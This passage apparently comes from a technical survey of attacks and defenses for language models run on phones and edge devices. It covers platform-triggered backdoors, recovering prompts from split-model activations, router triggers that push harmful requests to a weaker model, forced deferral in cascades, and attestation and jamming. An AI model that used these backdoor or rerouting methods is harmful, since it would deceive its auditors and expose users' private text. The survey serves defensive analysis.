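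In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that needs both a secret phrase and a runtime optimization to activate. They tested it on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a range that includes many edge models. The average success rate was 61.7 to 95.4 percent, depending on the optimization. One of the three optimizations was 8-bit quantization, so this attack overlaps with the quantization backdoors described earlier. The main tasks were choices between two answers, such as whether a film review was positive, and these are easier to manipulate than a long reply.

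These experiments used mostly server and desktop hardware. A phone's NPU differs more from a data-center GPU than two NVIDIA cards differ from each other, which should give an attacker a larger signal to exploit. But a model on a phone has usually also been quantized and converted to another file format, and these steps may erase the carefully placed differences. We therefore can't use the success rates to predict how well the attacks would work on phones.

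Further training removes much of the danger from backdoors. In Möller and colleagues' tests, a single training step on clean data left at most 6 percent of the backdoors working. Chen and colleagues' backdoor was more persistent and still succeeded 5 to 24 percent of the time in three models after fine-tuning. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that the strongest of their three defenses cut the success rate to 2 percent or less. Users who download a finished model file rarely have the means to retrain it, so the retraining falls to whoever prepares the model for release.

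### How the least protected device sets the limit

Devices differ in how they calculate and in how well they can protect a model, and some can't run it in a TEE. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey of microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances. It found that they are often too weak even for TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, but can still check their own software at startup. A microcontroller won't run a language model, but a gateway that does may depend on its readings.

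One weak device can undo the protection of all the others if they share a secret. Suppose a company ships the same proprietary model to 1,000 phones, and 990 of them keep it in a TEE. A thief can still steal the model by breaking into any one of the other ten. Similarly, when several devices split a model, an attacker will prefer to intercept the activations on the least protected one. By contrast, a stranger's weaker phone doesn't make a user's private messages on a well-protected phone less safe.

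Attestation can keep weak devices out. Before a laptop sends activations to another computer, it can require cryptographic proof that that computer is running approved software in a TEE. This works only if the system rejects devices that can't provide the proof. If it makes an exception for older hardware, an attacker can connect an older device or pretend to have one.

Mixed software also makes attestation harder to manage. If there are three runtimes, each in five versions, and four versions of the operating system, the laptop has to recognize 60 approved combinations. Each update adds more, and someone has to remove any that turn out to be vulnerable.

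### When variety protects

Variety in hardware and software can also stop an attack from spreading. When Chen and colleagues aimed their backdoor at one compiler on a GPU, it succeeded 99.79 percent of the time. In the other five settings, including the same compiler on a CPU, it succeeded about 10.8 percent of the time, which is no better than chance for a classifier with ten labels. Attackers also need to adjust the LeftoverLocals attack for other models and GPUs, and the same is true of an energy attack that depends on how a chip handles zeros.

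This protection is incomplete. Some of Chen and colleagues' backdoors also worked with other compilers, although they were not designed to, and one worked in every setting they tried. An attacker can also adapt a method to each target. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes an attack that activates a backdoor by physically disturbing a chip at the right moment. The attacker first has to study how that chip behaves, but the paper argues that the same method works on other chips because every processor loads, stores and adds numbers.

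A simple calculation shows when using several platforms helps. Suppose a company can run its 1,000 devices on one platform or divide them equally among four, and each platform has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

| | One platform | Four platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one device is vulnerable | 10% | 34% |
| Chance that all devices are vulnerable | 10% | 0.01% |
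| Average number of vulnerable devices | 100 | 100 |

Suppose each of four devices has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. If they are identical and share the same flaws, there is a 10 percent chance that all four are compromised together. If they differ and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴), while the chance that all four are compromised falls to 0.01 percent (0.1⁴). The average number of compromised devices is the same in both cases. Variety therefore increases the risk when an attacker needs only one device, as when stealing model weights or attacking a model split across several machines. It reduces the risk when the main concern is that all devices fail at once, for instance in a fleet of delivery vehicles.

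The calculation assumes that flaws on different platforms are independent. They aren't if all four platforms use the same faulty runtime, and then the company has the drawbacks of variety without the benefit. Using different processors also gives little protection against malicious instructions in an email, because these work through the meaning of the text.

Variety in hardware and software also makes it possible for an attacker to hide platform-triggered backdoors. If the auditor and all the users had identical hardware and software, a backdoor that activates on the users' devices would also activate during the audit.

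### Testing 144 combinations

Li and colleagues argue that two deployments of the same model can be open to quite different attacks, depending on precision, hardware and how the model is divided. Developers should therefore test the combinations their customers use, but the number grows quickly. With 4 weight formats, 3 runtimes, 4 processor types and 3 places to split the model, there are

4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations.

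If each test uses 400 prompts, the developer has to evaluate 57,600 answers.

A common shortcut in software testing is to cover every pair of settings at least once. Each test can cover only one of the 16 pairs of weight format and processor, so the developer needs at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough. In the plan below, A, B and C are the runtimes and 1, 2 and 3 are the split points.

| Weights | CPU | Phone GPU | Desktop GPU | NPU |
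|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | A1 | B2 | C3 | A1 |
| 8-bit | B3 | A2 | C1 | C2 |
| 4-bit | C2 | B3 | A2 | B1 |
| 2-bit | A2 | C1 | B3 | A3 |

Every row and column contains all three runtimes and all three split points, and the table includes every pairing of runtime and split point. The developer now has 6,400 answers to evaluate.

The plan can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. For example, if a model fails only with 4-bit weights, runtime A and a phone GPU, none of the 16 tests would reveal it, because they combine 4-bit weights and a phone GPU only with runtime B. The plan includes 16 of the 48 combinations of format, processor and runtime, so it would miss two thirds of such faults. Covering every combination of three settings takes at least 48 tests.

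Updates add to the testing. If users have two versions of each runtime, there are 288 combinations, and covering every pair takes at least 24 tests. Some combinations don't exist, though, because an NPU may not support every format. A sensible plan covers all pairs first, then adds the combinations that most customers have, even if separate tests already cover each of their pairs.

Chen and colleagues' targeted backdoor depends on the combination of compiler and processor, so a test plan of this kind would include the setting that activates it. But the tester would still see nothing unusual without the trigger pattern or, in Wang, Yang and colleagues' attack, the secret phrase. *FloatDoor* needs no phrase, so ordinary programming requests on the affected platform could expose it, provided the tester checks the generated code for vulnerabilities and compares the results with those from other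 platforms.

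## Recovering prompts from a model split across devices

Where developers split a model determines which activations leave the user's device. Whoever runs the next machine can often reconstruct the user's text from these activations, an attack called prompt inversion. They can also return false results.

### What the next machine receives

Suppose a phone runs the first k layers of Llama 3.2 3B and a server runs the rest. The phone sends a matrix with one row for each token and one column for each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation. For a prompt of 100 tokens at 2 bytes per number, the matrix takes up

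100 × 3,072 × 2 = 614,400 bytes,

or about 614 kB, compared with a few hundred bytes for the text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so 213 bytes would be enough to identify all 100 tokens. The matrix has almost 2,900 times as much space.

Every layer of a language model produces vectors of the same length, so the matrix stays the same size from layer to layer. Image classifiers usually shorten their vectors at successive layers, which forces them to discard detail. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) suspect that this constant width in language models is one reason inversion works, and they suggest varying it as a possible defense for future models.

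Encrypting the connection keeps the matrix from outsiders but not from the server's operator, who can save a decrypted copy, return correct results and try to recover the prompt later without the user noticing. If the server also runs the last layer, it generates the answer, so the operator can read the answer without any attack.

### Two ways back to the text

One way to recover a prompt is to search for text that produces the same activations as the prompt. The attacker needs the weights of the first k layers, which anyone can download if the model is public, but doesn't need to know what the prompt is about.

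An attacker can recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time, because each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 128,000 × 100 = 12.8 million guesses, whereas trying every possible text could take 128,000¹⁰⁰.

Suppose the attacker has already recovered "Look at the" and the next activation, shortened here to two numbers, is (2.01, 1.00). On the attacker's computer, trying "dog" as the next word gives (2.00, 1.00) and trying "cat" gives (1.60, 1.30). Their distances from the activation are 0.01 and 0.51, so the word is "dog". The match doesn't have to be exact, so small rounding differences between the two computers rarely matter.

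In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this search would recover a prompt perfectly but take too long on a large model. They reduce the choice to about 20 candidates per token, or about 2,000 guesses for 100 tokens. Ten of the candidates come from a rough numerical estimate of the input, and ten are another language model's predictions of the next word.

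The other method is to train a decoder, a second network that translates activations into text. The attacker doesn't need the weights, but must send many of their own texts through the same first layers and record the resulting activations. These texts should resemble the victim's prompts.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, simplified the decoder by having it identify each token separately instead of generating a whole sentence, so one error has little effect on the other tokens. This is possible because each activation mostly reflects its own token. When they compared two sentences that were identical except that one said "dog" and the other "cat", the first layer's activations differed much more for that word than for the words after it.

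An attacker also has to repeat the search for every prompt, and Dong and colleagues needed seven times as long and ten times as much memory for a model with 70 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. A decoder takes work to train, but can then process many users' prompts with little computation.

### How much text the attackers recovered

Qu and colleagues attacked three models with 65 to 70 billion parameters, using airline reviews, medical texts and court cases. In their main test, four participants shared Llama-65B, and the attacker received the activations after 60 of its 80 layers. The attack recovered the correct token at 88.4 percent of positions, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method.

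The tokens the attack fails to recover can be important. In one airline review, it got the flight number wrong and garbled parts of the first two sentences, but recovered the rest word for word. Across the reviews, it recovered 66 percent of names and other key terms in full. An attacker might therefore learn everything about a medical complaint except the patient's identity, although the rest of the text may be enough to work that out.

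The table compares attackers with different knowledge. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the recovered tokens match the originals. It differs from the percentage of tokens in the right place.

| What the attacker has | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Llama-65B | 88.4% of tokens (Qu and colleagues) |
| The public weights, but not the user's adapter | Guanaco-65B | 85.4% of tokens (Qu and colleagues) |
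| No weights; a decoder trained on general requests, used on mental health questions | Llama-3.3-70B | F1 of 90.8 (Dong and colleagues) |
| The same, used on programming questions | Llama-3.3-70B | F1 of 60.4 (Dong and colleagues) |
| No weights; many queries, with training texts like or unlike the victim's | Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5 and others | Over 90% in most tests (Luo and colleagues) |
| No weights, few queries and no training texts | Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5 and others | Usually over 50% (Luo and colleagues) |

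Dong and colleagues' decoder did much worse on programming questions because its training texts contained little like them, while Luo and colleagues' decoder still worked on unfamiliar subjects. The two studies used different models and texts, but the contrast suggests that the activations still contained the text of the programming questions, and that Dong and colleagues' decoder, which writes whole sentences, had trouble recovering it because the subject was unfamiliar.

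A private adapter also offers less protection than it might seem to. Qu and colleagues alternated between estimating the text and estimating the unknown adapter, and recovered more than 85 percent of tokens on all three adapted models they tried. For fine-tuned models whose weights they didn't know, Dong and colleagues trained a copy to imitate each model and then searched for the prompt. Their F1 score never exceeded 43, but a defender can't assume that an attacker will use this weaker method.

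Both groups ran their attacks on their own copies of the models, so the results don't show that anyone has spied on real users. Qu and colleagues warned the developers of Petals and LocalAI, two projects that let people share a model across their computers.

### Whether deeper splits are safer

Huang, Li and colleagues write that inverting activations to recover the prompt is trivial after two or three layers and difficult after 30 of 32. They call a split in the middle "the worst of both worlds" for security because the activations there contain rich information about the context. Many developers make the more general assumption that activations become harder to read as they pass through more layers.

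Dong and colleagues measured the effect of depth on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They used 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens and assumed the attacker had all the weights.

| Layers before the split | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Splitting the model after more layers made it harder to recover a whole prompt, but the attack's F1 score was higher after 24 layers than after 16. The attack worked better when the model was split after 2 or 8 layers than when it was split in the middle. Even after the last layer, the attacker recovered one prompt in 25 exactly.

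In Qu and colleagues' tests on Llama-65B, depth mattered less. Token accuracy fell from 93.2 percent after 16 layers to 87.5 percent after 64, and the share of names and key terms recovered in full fell from 77 to 66 percent. If Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly, a phone could run 22 of its 28 layers and still reveal most of the prompt. The phone would also be doing almost 80 percent of the work that the split was meant to offload.

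The choice of model can affect how much of a prompt can be recovered more than the depth of the split does. An attack on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after 14 of its 28 layers recovered programming questions almost completely, with an F1 score of 99.8 and 64 percent of one set of long prompts recovered exactly. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra term in the model's attention calculation is the cause, but they haven't tested this.

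A low recovery rate may also just reflect a weak attack. Dong and colleagues could not fully explain the dip in recovery after 16 layers, but noticed that their search stopped improving earlier there than after 24. Qu and colleagues tried a method from 2020 on Llama-7B, and it recovered 0.4 percent of tokens after four layers and none after eight. A developer who relied on that method would have concluded that four layers were enough to hide a prompt. Deeper splits are somewhat safer against the attacks tested so far, but none of these results shows that the prompt is impossible to recover.

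### Adding noise and removing detail

The simplest defense is to add random noise to the activations before sending them:

H̃ = H + N.

H is the original matrix, and each number in N comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A larger σ hides more of H but also disturbs the calculations in the remaining layers.

Adding noise to the activations protects the prompt poorly because the attacker can compare many numbers at once. Suppose two tokens produce activations that differ by 0.1 in each of 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 1 is ten times as large as any single difference, but the distance between the two activations is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. The attacker picks the wrong token only if the noise moves the activation more than half that distance toward the other one, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time.

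In Qu and colleagues' experiments, noise with σ = 1 lowered the attack's token accuracy only to 79.5 percent, while the quality of the model's answers fell severely. Dong and colleagues instead added noise to the input vectors of Llama-3-8B. With σ = 0.01, the model scored below 40 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, but their decoder worked almost as well as it did without noise. Noise strong enough to stop the decoder also made the model no better than guessing. Noise degrades the answers before it hides the prompt, probably because the remaining layers need finer detail than the identity of each token.

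Dong and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds enough noise to guarantee that changing the input changes the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means better privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. At ε = 5,000, where the model lost only a little accuracy, the guarantee is meaningless and the decoder worked as well as before. The noise did defeat their search for matching activations, which depends on precise values, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the defense worked.

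Reducing numerical precision fails as a defense for similar reasons. Running the model with 4-bit weights, as many phones already do, hardly affected Dong and colleagues' decoder. Qu and colleagues rounded the activations instead. The attack remained accurate at 8 bits, but at 4 bits both the attack and the model's answers became much worse.

Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, use training to determine what to hide. Their method reduces the mutual information between the prompt and the activations, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, while trying to preserve the model's usefulness. They report attack success up to 35 percent lower than with existing defenses. If an attack exposed 88 percent of the tokens, a similar reduction would still leave more than half exposed.

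Any such method must also leave in the activations whatever the server needs to answer the prompt. If a user asks for the phone number in an email and the server's layers produce it, the activations they received must have contained the number. Training can remove information that a particular task doesn't need, but a general assistant may need any word in the prompt.

### Shuffling the activations

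Permutation puts the numbers in each activation into a secret order. The server can still compute with them if the model's owner rearranges the weights to match, and the shuffling takes the phone almost no computation.

Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values. If an activation is (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 2.1), the server might receive (2.1, 0.3, 0.8, −1.2). An attacker with the original public weights can calculate the activation for each candidate token, sort its numbers from lowest to highest and compare them with the sorted numbers from the phone. For the correct token, both lists are −1.2, 0.3, 0.8, 2.1, so the attacker doesn't need to know the secret order. With 3,072 numbers, two different tokens are very unlikely to produce the same list.

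ArrowMatch exploited a similar weakness in shuffled model weights, whose columns kept their directions. Shuffling might still hide a prompt from someone without the original weights, but it is a poor choice for a model whose weights are public.

### Computing on hidden numbers

Cryptography can keep the activations secret while servers work on them. In secure multi-party computation, the phone splits each number into random shares and sends them to separate servers, which can't recover the number unless they cooperate. For example, the phone might split 5 into 17 and −12. To multiply 5 by 3, one server calculates 51 and the other calculates −36, and the results add up to 15.

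This works for addition and for multiplication by known weights, which make up most of a language model's computation. It doesn't work directly for other steps. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. It should leave 5 unchanged, but servers holding 17 and -12 would get 17 and 0, which add up to 17. The servers have to exchange more messages to calculate such steps without revealing the number, and every layer of a language model contains some of them.

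Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. Qu et al. and Dong et al. both consider it too slow for language models at present. This is a serious drawback for a phone that uses a second machine to get faster answers.

A TEE on the receiving machine is more practical. After attestation, the phone opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the machine's operator sees only encrypted data. Dong and colleagues recommend this approach and suggest AMD's SEV for processors and NVIDIA's H100 graphics card. Both are made for data centers, so they are better suited to splitting a model between a phone and a cloud service than between two office laptops.

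A TEE is slow without a protected accelerator. Even SecureInfer, which divides the work between a TEE and a GPU, ran at about half the speed of the GPU alone. Nayan and colleagues designed SecureInfer to prevent model theft, so it handles inputs and outputs on the ordinary processor outside the TEE, where an operator could read the prompt without inverting any activations. Developers therefore need to check whether a system's TEE protects prompts.

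### When the other machine returns wrong results

A machine that receives activations can also change the ones it passes on. Li and colleagues point out that this can alter the answer without changing the model's weights. If the model controls other software, the changed activations can also alter what the assistant does. A dishonest operator might instead run a smaller model to save money and claim to have run the agreed one.

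Encryption and digital signatures don't prevent this. They can prove that the numbers came from a particular machine and arrived unchanged, but not that the machine calculated them correctly.

One solution is redundant computation, in which two machines run the same layers and the phone compares their results. If the results differ, a third machine can settle which is right, provided the dishonest machines aren't working together. This at least doubles the amount of computation. It also harms privacy, because each additional machine receives the activations and can try to recover the prompt.

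Spot checks are cheaper. A trusted machine repeats a randomly chosen share p of the jobs, and the chance of catching an operator who falsifies n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the trusted machine checks 5 percent of jobs, an operator who falsifies 59 jobs has a 95 percent chance of being caught, but one who falsifies a single job, perhaps one containing a payment instruction, has only a 5 percent chance. Spot checks can therefore deter routine cheating more easily than a single targeted attack. The phone may also be unable to do the checking, since the model was probably split because its layers didn't all fit in the phone's memory.

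Both methods have to allow for rounding differences between honest machines, which would make a comparison of hashes raise false alarms. The checker has to compare the numbers themselves and accept the result if

‖H₁ − H₂‖ ≤ τ,

where H₁ and H₂ are the two results, the double bars mean the distance between them, and τ is the largest difference that the checker allows. If τ is too small, the checker rejects honest machines. If it is too large, a dishonest machine can hide a change within it.

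Even a well-chosen limit allows some cheating. In the earlier rounding example, two honest devices gave "Sure" scores of 10.0 and 10.2, while "Sorry" scored 10.1. A checker has to accept both results, so a dishonest device can choose either word. The checker should also give both devices the same tokens at every step and compare their activations, because complete answers may differ even if both devices are honest.

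Exact comparison is possible if every device uses the same integer arithmetic, because integer sums don't depend on the order of addition as long as they don't overflow. But the devices would also need identical rules for rounding and for steps such as turning scores into probabilities, and many accelerators don't follow the same rules.

A TEE avoids most of these problems, because the operator can't change the calculation from outside. The phone then needs only one other machine, so it doesn't have to reveal the prompt to a second one to check the first. But this protection depends on the TEE, which an operator with physical access to the hardware may be able to attack.

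## Devices that join, leave, move and run low on power

When a phone can't run a request alone, software called a scheduler decides which available machine to use. The choice changes as laptops leave, batteries run down and connections weaken. An attacker who can influence this decision can get the scheduler to send the user's data to the attacker's machine, without breaking into the user's device.

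### Misleading the scheduler

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes *Splitwise*, a system that learns where to split a model between device and cloud based on the available bandwidth and energy. Schedulers for other computing tasks also consider signal quality and delay, according to *Reinforcement Learning-Empowered Mobile Edge Computing for 6G Edge Intelligence* (2022).

A simple scheduler might first rule out machines that lack approval or have less than 20 percent battery. For each remaining machine it estimates

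time = (requests waiting + 1) × seconds per request + data ÷ connection speed

and picks the shortest. Suppose a phone has to send 3 MB of activations at 10 MB per second, and each request takes 2 seconds to process. A gateway with one request waiting would need 2 × 2 + 0.3 = 4.3 seconds. A hostile laptop with four waiting would need 10.3 seconds, but if it reports an empty queue, the scheduler expects 2.3 seconds and chooses it.

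| Input | False information | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Load | A hostile device reports an empty queue | More users' data |
| Battery | An honest device appears nearly empty | The phone falls back on its own, weaker model |
| Signal | Interference makes an honest connection look poor | Requests move to the attacker's device, or service stops |
| Trust | A hostile device presents another device's approval | Access to the group |

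Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on systems without language models. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which weak radio interference changed the signal quality that a scheduler observed, so it sent tasks to a server the attacker chose. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles* (2021), the attacker falsified the feedback that a scheduler used to learn where to place services for connected vehicles. The system corrected its placements 87 times on average without an attack, but only once or twice when half the traffic was under attack, and some servers became overloaded. Delays rose by up to 90 percent when the attacker targeted particular services.

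The battery and trust attacks in the table follow from the scheduling rule. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of voice assistants at the edge, warns that fallback can move a request to a machine with different security policies, but it finds limited evidence from deployed assistants.

A scheduler can partly protect itself by timing responses instead of relying on what devices report. This exposes a slow laptop that reports being idle, but a hostile machine that is fast will still receive requests.

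### Steering requests to another model

Many systems also choose between a small model and a large one, and experiments on this choice have used language models. A router picks the model before either has answered. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B. They set each router to send half the queries to each model, then put a trigger, text designed to change the router's choice, in front of every query.

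The table shows the results of an attack method from *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) in which the attacker can see the router's scores. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of queries that the trigger moved, out of those that would otherwise have gone to the other model. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests that the whole system answered, before and after the attack.

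| Router | Math questions moved to GPT-4o | Math questions moved to Mixtral | Harmful requests moved to Mixtral | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6 | 74.2 | 23.4 | 45.2 → 52.4 |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2 | 94.8 | 92.4 | 42.8 → 73.4 |
| Similarity ranking | 89.6 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 45.2 → 58.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 85.8 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 40.4 → 39.5 |

Moving queries to the stronger model was easier, probably because strange text makes a query look more complicated. With the Llama router, triggers meant to select Mixtral sometimes sent more queries to GPT-4o.

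The difference between the two models explains the loss of safety. Mixtral answered 76 percent of the harmful requests and GPT-4o 10.4 percent. With matrix factorization, the trigger sent 96.2 percent of them to Mixtral, so the expected rate is

0.962 × 76 + 0.038 × 10.4 = 73.5 percent,

almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues measured.

When the small model runs on a phone and the large one in the cloud, a trigger can also make private text leave the phone. These experiments don't show how easily a stranger could do this. They used Mixtral-8x7B, which is too large for a phone, and put the trigger at the start of the query, whereas a stranger's text would usually appear in the middle, inside an email.

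Zhang and colleagues also built a filter that compares each query with normal ones. They report that it detected over 99 percent of queries with existing triggers and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5 percent of normal queries on average. The filter learns from examples of known triggers, so unfamiliar kinds would be harder to detect.

A cascade, unlike a router, has the small model answer first and calls the large one only if the small one seems unsure. *Routing Without Training* (2026) proposes a similar approach for phones that estimates the local model's reliability from its own behavior.

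An attacker can deliberately lower the small model's confidence. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this by adding a specially designed 16-pixel-wide border to pictures. One of their small models was Gemma 4 E2B, which can run on phones. On one set of questions about pictures, the average probability it assigned to its chosen answer fell from 87 to 4 percent. In most tests, the small model passed nearly all the questions to the large model, even with a threshold that normally passed on only a few. Compressing the pictures, adding noise or reducing the number of colors did not restore normal behavior.

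Designing the border requires the small model's output probabilities, which anyone can compute from public weights. The attacker in this study is a customer who wants better answers at the provider's expense. On a phone, this kind of border on a stranger's picture might cause the phone to upload the picture and the user's question, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

Stopping too early is also a risk. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, compare a cascade with its large model used alone. For two models, their result amounts to

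extra error = share answered by the small model × (small model's error rate − large model's error rate),

where both error rates refer to the requests that the small model answers. If the small model answers 60 percent of requests and the error rates are 15 and 10 percent, the cascade loses 3 percentage points. If an attack raises the share to 80 percent and the error rates to 55 and 15, it loses 32.

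One attack on model cascades adds text that misleads both the small model and the decision step. In tests on 33 cascades, it reduced accuracy by up to 84.6 percent, and increased token cost by up to 148.9 percent and running time by up to 108.9 percent. These maximums came from attacks that each pursued a single aim.

### Overloading the cloud without sending more requests

Forcing requests to the large model can also slow it down for other users. Gu and colleagues studied this with a small image classifier on a Jetson board and a larger one on a cloud GPU. Slight changes to the images raised the share the board sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 percent.

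The cloud classifier could process about 36.5 pictures per second. Suppose users submit 50 per second and the board normally passes on 46 percent, or 23 per second. If attackers submit half of the 50 and force all of theirs to the cloud, the load becomes

25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5 per second.

The cloud is now at full capacity, although users submit no more pictures than before. In a simulated queue, the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests grew about tenfold. The factor ranged from 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests were spread over time.

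Attackers can evade a per-device limit on cloud requests by creating fake device identities. In the simulation, 25 attackers created 250 identities. Each identity made 0.1 cloud requests per second, far below the limit of 0.69, but together they made 25 per second.

Gu and colleagues therefore gave priority to users who had proved their identity. Only 0.1 percent of these users' cloud requests took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5 percent for honest users who had not proved theirs. A shared limit on all unidentified users removed nearly all the long delays, but partly by returning the small model's answer instead of the cloud model's. This reduced estimated accuracy for honest users from 89.7 to 85.5 percent, so the defense caused some of the fallback to a weaker model that an attacker might want.

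### False devices and old permissions

False devices are more dangerous when they process requests, because they receive users' activations and can recover the text from them. Having the other devices vote on who can join doesn't help if an attacker can register most of the voters. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* mentions a design in which several language models cooperate through a blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls, and reports that the design defended a wireless network against false base stations. Such a system still needs a way to stop one attacker from posing as many members.

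Attestation can tie membership to real hardware, but an attacker may try to reuse an old proof. A signature made yesterday still verifies today, even if the laptop that made it has since been compromised. To prevent replay, the phone sends a new random number and accepts only a signed proof that includes it. The proof should also include the key for the current connection. Otherwise an attacker's computer could forward the random number to an uncompromised one and present the reply as its own.

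A fresh proof still describes the laptop at only one moment. If the phone repeats the check every 10 minutes and an attacker takes over the laptop at a random time between checks, the phone trusts it for another 5 minutes on average. Repeating the check helps only if the takeover changes something that attestation measures. Many systems measure a program when it loads, so they can miss an attacker who exploits it while it is running.

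A device can also keep its permissions after it leaves the group. If a stolen laptop has an access key that is valid for a day, it may keep receiving activations for up to a day unless someone cancels the key. Shorter-lived keys reduce this time. For 1,000 devices, replacing hourly keys with five-minute keys increases renewals from 1,000 to 12,000 an hour, or about three per second, which a server can easily handle. The bigger drawback is lower reliability, because a device that can't reach the server for five minutes loses access. An attacker who jams the connection can therefore shut devices out sooner.

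Repeated attestation also takes time. If one check took a second, running it every 10 minutes would use less than 0.2 percent of the time, but running it before every 4-second request would make each request take 25 percent longer. A reasonable compromise is to check when a device joins, after every software update, at regular intervals and before especially sensitive requests.

These measures fit zero trust, in which a device does not get access just because it is on the right network. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying every data request, tool call and message between models, granting only the access each task needs, and monitoring the system continuously.

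They also recommend using the least capable model that can handle a request. This could make a system less safe, since Mixtral answered about seven times as many harmful requests as GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Developers can restrict which files and tools a model may use without choosing a weaker model.

### Conversations left behind

A user who walks from one room to another may connect to a different gateway in the middle of a conversation. The new gateway needs either the key-value cache or the text to rebuild it from. For the Llama 3.2 3B conversation of 8,192 tokens, the cache is 0.94 GB and would take 75 seconds to send over a 100 Mbps connection. The text is only tens of kilobytes, but the new gateway has to process it again.

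Either way, the first gateway may keep its copy. The text is directly readable, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the conversation from the cache. An honest gateway can encrypt each conversation with a separate key and delete that key when the user leaves, which makes any remaining encrypted copies unreadable. A hostile gateway can save the conversation before deleting anything, and the phone cannot reliably detect this.

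The transfer can also go wrong at the receiving gateway. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* warns that a system with poor records of where data came from may attach that data to the wrong user. The new gateway should therefore check that the cache matches the user, the conversation and the exact model version before loading it.

### Listening to and jamming the radio link

Wireless connections let an attacker listen from nearby without joining the network. Encryption hides the text but not when or how much a device transmits. Jamming, which drowns out a signal with noise, can cut the connection. *Security in Mobile Edge Caching with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes attackers who observe how a device sends its work elsewhere, then choose whether to jam the signal, eavesdrop or set up a false server. The device can respond by learning to change its channel, its power or how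 much work it sends.

*Beyond Wireless Security* (Xie, Chen and Liu, 2026) argues that encryption is often too slow for language models at the edge. This is doubtful for ordinary encryption. At an assumed speed of 1 GB per second, encrypting 3 MB of activations takes 3 milliseconds, much less time than most devices need to generate a few words.

They also suggest that jamming could corrupt "do not" into "do", reversing an instruction. This is possible on an unprotected connection, but ordinary networks check messages for errors, and authenticated encryption rejects any altered message. On a properly protected connection, jamming is more likely to stop the service or trigger a fallback than to change a word.

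Xie and colleagues propose covert communication, which hides that a device is transmitting. The server sends its answers at such low power that they blend into the background noise. The server's processor also gives off electromagnetic signals while running the model, so the server performs meaningless matrix multiplications to disguise the real ones. It also processes sensitive tokens at a higher clock speed, which gives an eavesdropper less time to record them.

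The system then looks for the fastest settings that satisfy

false alarm rate + missed detection rate ≥ 1 − ε.

An eavesdropper who guesses at random has a total error of 1. With ε = 0.1, the system must keep the eavesdropper's total error at 0.9 or more, so observation is hardly better than guessing. A smaller ε hides the activity better but slows the answer.

Xie and colleagues tested the proposal in a numerical simulation with one user, one server and one eavesdropper in a 50-by-50-meter square. They also recorded a server's processor use and found that the dummy calculations hid the peaks caused by real requests. But they report no radio transmissions or measurements of electromagnetic signals, so the recording doesn't show that the dummy calculations would fool an eavesdropper with an antenna. Changing the clock speed could even reveal when the server is processing something sensitive.

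The dummy work also keeps the processor busy all the time, which a server on mains power may be able to sustain but a phone on battery can't. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that covert communication doesn't filter out malicious prompts, so at best it supplements encryption and other defenses.

### Draining the battery

An attacker can also waste a phone's energy by making the model write more. If each token takes 2 joules, an assumed figure that varies with the phone and the model, a message that causes 500 extra tokens uses an extra 1,000 joules. That is about 1.9 percent of a full 15 watt-hour battery, which holds 54,000 joules. At 20 tokens per second, the message also keeps the model busy for an extra 25 seconds.

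One such message is a nuisance, but if the assistant automatically summarizes every incoming email, 54 of these messages would use as much energy as a full battery holds. Once the battery falls below the scheduler's threshold, the phone may also start sending later requests, including private text, to the cloud.

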